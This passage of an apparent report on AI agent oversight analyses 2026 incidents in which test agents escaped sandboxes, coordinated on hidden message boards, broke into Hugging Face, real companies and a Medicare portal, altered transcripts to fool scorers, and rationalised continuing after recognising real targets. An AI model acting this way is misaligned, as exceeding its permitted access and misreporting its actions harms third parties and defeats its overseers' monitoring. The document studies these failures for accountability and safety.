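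Outside evidence also has to be relevant to the question being checked. The supplied checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran the code rather than relying on the agent's opinion of it, but they never tested a refund. Similarly, a changed balance shows that a payment went through, but not that anyone authorised it.

Evidence also has to arrive in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if the person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. A card statement can reveal the duplicate order only after the shop has charged the card. Software that checked the shop's order page before the second click could have prevented the duplicate without anyone having to watch.

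### What studies ought to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. None of the experiments in this section measures that directly, and the measures they do use can give conflicting results.

A user study should first measure whether participants detect errors, but it should include correct runs as well as faulty ones, because someone who rejects everything finds every error. Participants' confidence can't replace measuring detection. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Gaze patterns and heart-rate data didn't reliably indicate who would catch a defect.

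Users can also intervene badly, even after noticing an error. The participants who noticed the estimated aquarium price still didn't get the correct price, and the people who edited correct plans in He and colleagues' experiment introduced errors. A study should therefore record whether an intervention fixed the problem and whether it damaged anything else.

A display that speeds up review isn't necessarily better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. For an agent that is still running, the important question is whether the person reacts before an irreversible step. Workload measures should include the effect on the person's other tasks, as the arithmetic scores did in the Sidekick study.

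Recovery gets the least attention. In the toner example, a study could record whether the manager cancels both subscriptions, gets the second payment back and checks for other orders. Chang and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery, since they counted the errors that remained in the spreadsheet, but correcting a score is much easier than reversing a payment.

Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding standard, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Testing this requires comparing the pair with each working separately. Participants in the Sidekick study did both tasks without the agent and scored lower than they did with it, but the study had no condition in which the agent worked unsupervised.

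The existing results probably don't fully apply to ordinary work. The tasks took minutes, so the studies didn't measure how people supervise an agent after months of seeing it usually succeed. Participants also had unusually good reasons to be suspicious, since half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong and the Sidekick participants received their scores after every session. People who rarely encounter errors may well catch a smaller share of them.

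On the other hand, participants had little at stake. Participants in the study by He and colleagues earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and pay in the Sidekick study didn't depend on performance. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

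Some studies also simulated part of the technology. In Apple's *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a researcher played the agent for 20 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real agent runs but wrote the annotations by hand, and software that generates them could add its own mistakes. Researchers can count the errors people miss by planting them, but the results depend on which errors they choose. The share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another.

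## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings that were seen and not connected

In the user studies, one person usually supervised one agent. In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents taking a test of hacking ability. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents breaking out of their limits three times in the previous seven weeks, but nobody connected the warnings in time.

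The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it left out safeguards it gives its customers. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around this isolation through a shared service for installing software, then used login details that people had left exposed online to enter Hugging Face's systems and extend their access from there.

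According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers seems small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to concern tests of this kind, according to Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

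### What people saw and decided

The table combines these two accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they took it for | What they lacked | Who could have stopped the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Not stated | A process that brought the sighting to those who later led the security response | OpenAI, which names no one |
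| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of OpenAI's internal network; responders trace it to ExploitGym and find a message board | Something that didn't require stopping the test | Apparently, the knowledge that agents had gained control of the software service the day before | Whoever the on-call responders advised |
| 4 to 7 July | The software service fails; responders find that someone had gained administrator access to it | A security problem in one service | Awareness among the leaders in charge of the message board and its significance | Whoever approved the restart on 7 July |
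| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's detection software flags an intrusion | An attack by autonomous agents | The identity of the model and its operator | OpenAI, which hadn't noticed; Hugging Face could only lock the agents out |
| 16 to 17 July | OpenAI learns of the breach from Hugging Face's disclosure and asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | A breach at another company | Any known link to its own tests | OpenAI |
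| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI's security tool flags unusual activity involving credentials | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, unrelated to Hugging Face | The link, until the two companies compared evidence on 20 July | OpenAI's responders, who began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to defend. The responders had found that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network, even though the test depended on isolating them. OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff saw no need to stop. A pause would presumably have done little harm, since no customer relied on the test and OpenAI could have run it again later.

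The response to the outage a week later was more thorough. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known weakness and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. But these steps repaired only the service. OpenAI put its research model back into the test, although it had trained that model during a period when agents were using message boards and unauthorised internet access. Just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet by another path, and by that evening they had a new message board.

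Rebuilding the service had also erased the old board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. But OpenAI's own responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, so the knowledge was not limited to a research team with no role in security.

### What a single transcript could show

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, so no agent's transcript contained the whole attack. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. The next morning it found a first way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent confirmed the discovery on the board, and hundreds more abandoned other projects to join in.

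Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and several of these runs crashed or broke. Someone who read the transcript of only one such run might have taken it for an ordinary technical failure, though on the board it counted as a successful experiment.

But a single transcript could still show that isolation had failed. Agents that found the board often wrote about it in their chain of thought, and one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A reader who saw such a transcript had enough reason to stop the test without knowing about the other 1,199 agents, although understanding the attack required many transcripts.

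Random checks would have had a good chance of including such a transcript. If 20,000 agents took the test and 1,200 of them used the board, a random sample of 50 transcripts would include at least one of the 1,200 with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 1,200 ÷ 20,000)^50 = 95%

With 50,000 agents, the probability would still be 70%. These figures apply to the whole period, and the probability would have been lower on the first evening.

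Reading the sample would have been the difficult part, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and the reading pace assumed earlier for the Magentic-One log, one million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. Fifty transcripts of that length would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model had itself taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The model also left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and they took some time to notice.

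The transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors use a different record.

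### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face could judge the activity more easily than OpenAI could. No outsider was entitled to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so the activity was an intrusion whatever its purpose. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into something, so a network scan or a captured password probably looked like part of the exercise. Tracing the scan to a hacking test on 27 June may even have reassured the responders.

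Hugging Face, which uses an AI model to sort security data, also connected several signals that together revealed the intrusion. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours.

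Hugging Face didn't detect the breach immediately. The breach began on a Saturday, and the company cut off the agents' access the following Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend delayed its response.

By Monday the attack had lost most of its participants. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know which. OpenAI's systems may therefore have halted much of the attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

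Hugging Face could describe the attacker's behaviour but not identify its owner. It wrote in its 16 July disclosure that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's software service in its own investigation, so each company had held part of the evidence before they connected it in one conversation.

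### The monitor that wasn't running

Before the incident, OpenAI was using software to monitor models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the July tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

A retrospective test can show that the evidence was available. The agents' reasoning was often frank. One agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then gave a reason to continue. Agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, even those that tried to falsify their recorded actions.

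The test is weaker evidence of what a monitor would have caught before anyone knew what to look for. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. It doesn't say whether the monitor behind the one-day claim had been improved in this way.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. As with approval prompts, even a low rate can make most alerts false when deviations are rare, and they are rarest at the start of an incident. About 50 agents had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. The table assumes that 20,000 agents were running and that a monitor flagged 90% of the agents on the board.

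| Wrongly flagged share of other agents (invented) | Justified alerts | False alerts | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 998 | 4% |
| 1% | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 20 | 69% |

A low rate is especially hard to achieve in a hacking test, where the monitor has to distinguish a forbidden break-in from the one the agent is supposed to attempt. OpenAI says the safeguards that block dangerous requests from customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But those safeguards would presumably also have flagged agents that followed the rules, so they couldn't have identified the ones that escaped.

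Even a good alert might not have changed the outcome, because an extra day's warning helps only if someone acts on it. The monitor would presumably have raised the alert between 8 and 10 July, after the new message board appeared. An ordinary security tool had already led responders to an earlier board on 27 June, and the test continued.

The result also may not apply to later models. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it runs models of its more capable Astra class with tools. This monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing, as July's research model did. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, the same monitor would provide less warning, and tests on July's transcripts couldn't measure the difference. Astra therefore needs its own tests, with known violations planted in its runs.

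People also have to interpret what the monitor finds. OpenAI says the search for solutions to the test was a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already considered their tasks impossible. Both accounts rely on the agents' written reasoning, but they suggest somewhat different remedies, because hiding the answers more securely wouldn't deter an agent that is investigating the scorer.

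The word "authorization" in a transcript can also mislead. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and proceeded. No person had approved anything, but someone skimming the transcript could easily have thought that a person had.

### Who can stop a test, and who can restart it

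*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), a follow-up to Singh's primer with Passi, argues that evidence of failure has to reach people who can intervene. Singh objects to saying the agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the conditions OpenAI created. In his account, researchers, security staff, infrastructure operators and Hugging Face each saw a different kind of problem, and each kind suggested a different response. More reviewers wouldn't have helped unless someone used their findings to judge the evaluation as a whole.

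Singh pays particular attention to the restart. He draws on sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which describes a "normalization of deviance" in which repeated judgements that a technical problem was manageable became reasons to accept further problems. He wants OpenAI's safety team to assess what research and security staff have found before work resumes. The team should be able to demand changes beyond the repaired service and refuse a restart if the evidence for the safeguards is insufficient. OpenAI should also record its evidence and reasons so that others can examine the decision.

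The comparison with Challenger fits the advice of 27 June better than it fits the restart on 7 July. For a deviation to become normal, people have to know about it and keep accepting it. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders responsible in July didn't know about the message board, so they had no earlier judgement to build on. Singh's proposal also addresses this lack of information, because a safety team that had to collect findings from both groups would have been much more likely to consider the sightings from May and June alongside the compromise in July.

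But it would not guarantee a better decision. The on-call staff on 27 June knew about the message board and still advised against stopping. A safety team at the same company could reach the same conclusion, especially if a product launch depended on the test. An outsider could at least check the written reasons.

OpenAI concedes part of this. It writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more convincing. OpenAI can fairly be excused for not predicting an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the responders didn't need hindsight to see on 27 June that the agents were no longer isolated.

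OpenAI has since changed its rules so that a severe alert from a monitor pages security and research staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. People who want to continue now need evidence that the activity is safe, whereas in June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it.

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause within 30 minutes of the page would have come before the agents gained that access, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and at the time it looked like unusual account activity.

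OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and on a protocol for who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These are the right decisions to assign, but OpenAI hasn't said which people or teams will make them. A protocol that lets the team running the test approve a restart would not satisfy Singh.

Several other changes don't depend on anyone noticing a warning. OpenAI removed the shared software service from this research environment, put the agents in stronger sandboxes and restricted their network access. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

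### One company in three roles

OpenAI built the models, ran the test and set the tasks, so it was builder, deployer and director, as Uber was in Tempe. Other parties probably also count as causes under Porter and colleagues' test. JFrog's and Hugging Face's software had unknown vulnerabilities, and some Hugging Face users had left their login details exposed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for other ways. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

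But none of these parties had a duty to keep OpenAI's agents inside its test, and none of them could have stopped it. Hugging Face, an affected party, owes its own users a secure platform, but that doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

The OpenAI on-call staff who gave the advice on 27 June could easily become a moral crumple zone. Their advice seems wrong, and it is fair to ask them to explain it. But OpenAI had no clear rule for when agents' misbehaviour required a stop, and its monitors didn't cover these tests. More of the responsibility rests with the leaders who decided how to contain and monitor the agents, and with whoever approved the restart.

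OpenAI's main excuse is that the incident resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its president, Greg Brockman, also says in *The Defender's Window* that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. This is believable, but the test was meant to find out how capable the models were, so OpenAI shouldn't have relied on a low estimate when it designed the containment.

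The events of May also weaken the excuse. On 13 May an agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used such credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity of 26 May is connected to the July breach, and it doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time. Still, six weeks before the attack, OpenAI's systems had recorded agents using strangers' Hugging Face accounts. In Baum and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has an excuse for not foreseeing the scale of the harm, but a poor one for not guarding against this kind of harm.

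Having one company in all three roles makes responsibility easier to assign but harder to enforce. A firm that buys an agent can demand an explanation from the builder when something goes wrong, but here OpenAI would have had to demand one from itself. OpenAI has an internal safety group and a board committee that reviewed its response, but outside pressure came mainly from people with no formal power over the company. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also wanted details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes Brockman dodging journalists' questions while the investigation continued.

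OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after it linked the intrusion to its own agents, and published its technical report five weeks later, which is considerably more than the minimum. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking.

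### What the outside investigators could ask

Wijk and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the original chains of thought, let them question its researchers, and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They took no payment except the computing credits.

But the agreement limited them to seven questions, mostly about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, and none about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned changes, so they didn't check the claim about the chain-of-thought monitor. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first sighting in May and the alert on 19 July. The period included the alert of 27 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 7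 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in between.

METR had previously described a much broader inquiry. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises it, a full investigation would also cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, whereas Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI.

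OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. More unusually, they disclose that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it confirms a weakness of voluntary access, which gives investigators a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

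Singh concludes that evaluators need time to verify evidence, a remit that covers company decisions, and protection against losing access when their conclusions are unwelcome. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* goes further and wants access like the NTSB's, required by law for severe incidents if companies won't grant it. The NTSB's Tempe investigation shows what this could add, because it examined Uber's decision to remove the second operator and its failure to check the cabin footage, as well as the software's behavior in the last six seconds before the crash. A comparable inquiry at OpenAI would start by interviewing the staff who advised against stopping the test on 27 June about what they knew and whom they told.

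## Contractor-run tests and the Australian Medicare portal: who noticed and who was told

Hugging Face noticed its intruder without help. Several other organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 found out only when the agent's builder reviewed its old records and told them. Because the builder held the evidence, the victims could not respond until someone at that company had read the records and decided to share what they found.

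### Isolated tests with a live internet connection

Irregular, an Israeli startup, runs hacking tests for AI laboratories. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic's models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player must break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The machines were online, although Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

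| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software | 15 real systems ran the package; the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure | Suspected it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
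| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the system clock showed 2026.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, 85 to 114 days before Anthropic identified it on 24 July. Anthropic had transcripts in which Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and it says both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. PyPI's security software had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but removing a package doesn't reveal which laboratory's test produced it.

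OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next. On Monday 27 July, it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Irregular attributed the incidents at OpenAI and Meta to the same fault, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and Meta said it had learned of its own case from Irregular. Because the laboratories shared a contractor, one mistake exposed several of them, but one laboratory's discovery could also reach the others.

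Simple monitoring would probably have caught this much sooner. No connections to the public internet were allowed, so software could have flagged every connection with hardly any false alarms. It would have had plenty of time. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* cites an investigation by the US publication Effort, which found that some agents had scanned outside networks for as long as 34 hours.

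That rule works only if a test is meant to be offline. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the best way to measure some models' hacking ability may be to give them controlled access to realistic environments, including the internet. In such tests, someone would have to maintain a list of the systems an agent may contact, and the alarm's accuracy would depend on that list.

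### A configuration error and what it leaves unexplained

At a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure at Irregular. He said staff had not set up the isolation as they intended, and the models had not subverted any safeguards. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it the same day. He has given few technical details, even in an 11,000-word blog post in August.

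Anthropic's account is compatible with this but spreads the fault more widely. The company describes a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither of them knew about the open connection. If Anthropic had asked for an offline environment and Irregular set it up wrongly, Irregular failed to do its job, but if each company assumed that the other had closed the connection, nobody had been made responsible for closing it. Neither Lahav nor Anthropic says what each side believed it had agreed to.

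A configuration error explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real. The same-day fix is weak evidence of good oversight, because nobody had noticed the problem for about three months. Hindustan Times describes a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed later, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. If the agent tried to stop and couldn't, the test had a second design fault besides the open internet connection.

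Effort concluded that Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility". It also found that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems, and Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear list of targets would probably have prevented the incidents. That seems too optimistic about Mythos 5, which believed the systems it was attacking weren't real, so an instruction to spare real systems wouldn't have restrained it. A firewall that blocked every address outside the exercise would have stopped the attacks whatever the model believed.

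### What a contract can pass on

A laboratory can pay a contractor to build the test environment, close its connections, watch the logs during a run and report faults. Irregular was well placed to do most of this. It had about 35 employees, according to PitchBook, so it may have struggled to watch every run for four large laboratories, but it was well able to check its own network settings.

Other duties follow from decisions that only the builder makes. Anthropic chose to run its models without their usual safeguards, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. It therefore had a duty to check the containment or demand proof that someone else had. A simple check, such as trying to load a public web page from the test machine, would probably have exposed the problem before the first run. Anthropic also wrote the false statement in the prompt, and only Anthropic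 could train the models to stop when a target turned out to be real.

The duty to warn victims can't depend on the contract either. Anthropic and Irregular could have agreed on who would send the warning, but the organisations that the models broke into couldn't have enforced that agreement because they weren't parties to it, and they didn't know there was anything to ask about. The duty has to fall on whoever holds the evidence, and in this case that was at least Anthropic.

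Baum and colleagues hold that one party's answerability doesn't reduce another's, so on their view Irregular's admission doesn't reduce what Anthropic has to explain. Anthropic seems to accept much of this, since it says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But that commitment is about repairs, in the spirit of a blameless review, and doesn't identify which decision was wrong or who made it. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with Irregular, so it faced little sanction from losing customers in the weeks after the disclosures.

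### 83 days at the Medicare portal

The harm in Australia came from an internal OpenAI agent, with no contractor involved. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent was researching public spending on medicine. It had internet access but not the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. One of its sources was a portal that publishes aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that when the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block.

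The agent had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The company and the government describe the information involved as non-sensitive or aggregate.

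The table is based on emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Dates are in Australian time.

| Period | Length | Who knew | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody, though OpenAI had the records | By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach |
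| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI | OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 10 to 11 September | 36 hours | OpenAI | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email in a daily check |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | OpenAI and the agency's technical staff | The agency confirmed the flaw, told the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
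| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Also the minister responsible for the agency | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Also senior ministers | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. For the first 54 days, therefore, it had failed to read records it already had, much as Anthropic had. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew that a government server would run a stranger's commands and Services Australia didn't, which is harder to excuse. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figure may not apply to a flaw that nobody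 had published, but other people's agents could have found it the same way.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. When asked why OpenAI hadn't gone to ministers, he said its staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

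That explains why OpenAI chose the agency, but not why it used that inbox. OpenAI also had a much better channel. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach didn't come up, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI had documented the breach almost three weeks earlier, though Altman may not have known about it.

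### How the warning changed on its way up

Services Australia also lost some time, because the email went to an inbox that staff check once a day, a poor place to receive news of an intrusion, and because of the weekend. Even so, the agency took the portal offline less than six days after OpenAI sent the email, which OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to send.

A briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September reported no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted "data". OpenAI's email had made a narrower claim. It reported no evidence of deletion or of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, but disclosed that the model had read internal files and created one. The briefing also rated the incident "low impact", which was probably right about privacy, but a reader could easily have missed that an outsider had been able to run commands on the server.

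Services Australia did at least check its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, so it didn't rely only on the company that had caused the breach.

The government wasn't eager to publish either. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would release anything without the other's consent. Some secrecy was reasonable while the portal was still online, but he wrote this three days after it went offline.

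### What Australia did next

A separate rapid review by government agencies led to 18 recommendations, which the government accepted on 10 November. The government has not released the full report, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders can't see how the review judged OpenAI's conduct or the agency's. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, quotes the two recommendations that deal with notice. One is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour as well as hacking. The other is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

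The government also plans a regulator with the power to fine companies that don't report quickly, and its agencies will examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that until then, telling victims is up to the companies. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

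Nobody has been penalised for the breach. The Australian Federal Police said it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It did not find that OpenAI had broken no law, although HeadTopics summarises its position that way. OpenAI had to answer for the breach in public, which it had largely avoided doing after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) noted that Kwon flew in to apologise and take questions from politicians, though Altman declined to appear.

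Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is good advice, since the portal was an old system and hostile agents will look for the same flaws, but it doesn't change what OpenAI owed Services Australia once it knew.

### What a 70-day median measures

Long delays seem to be common. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in only 12%. Manifold found that they had not fully revealed 92%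 of the "core details" of the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings.

Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look poorly supervised, but a bigger problem is that the ledger can include only incidents that someone has made public. If another 30 incidents from the same period were still secret, and all of them took longer to emerge than the 59 on the list, the median of all 89 would be the 45th shortest delay. That is about three-quarters of the way from the shortest known delay to the longest in the ranking, so the true median could be well above 70 days.

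The list, with 59 incidents in 15 months, also can't be close to complete. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, though the two organisations presumably count different things. The searches that OpenAI and Anthropic began in July may bias the median the other way. They brought up many old incidents at once, which would lengthen the median even if companies had not become slower to report.

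Starting the clock at the agent's first action also combines two kinds of delay, as the year's best-documented cases show.

| | Anthropic's earliest incident of the three | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First action to discovery | 85 to 114 days | Up to 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 3 days | At least 29 days |
| First action to public disclosure | 91 to 120 days | 97 days |

Manifold's measure gives the two companies similar results, although their delays came at different stages. Anthropic was slow to look for a breach but quickly reported what it found, while OpenAI found its breach sooner but waited to report it. More monitoring would shorten the time it takes to find a breach, and a reporting deadline would shorten the wait before it is reported.

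### Scripts that never ran

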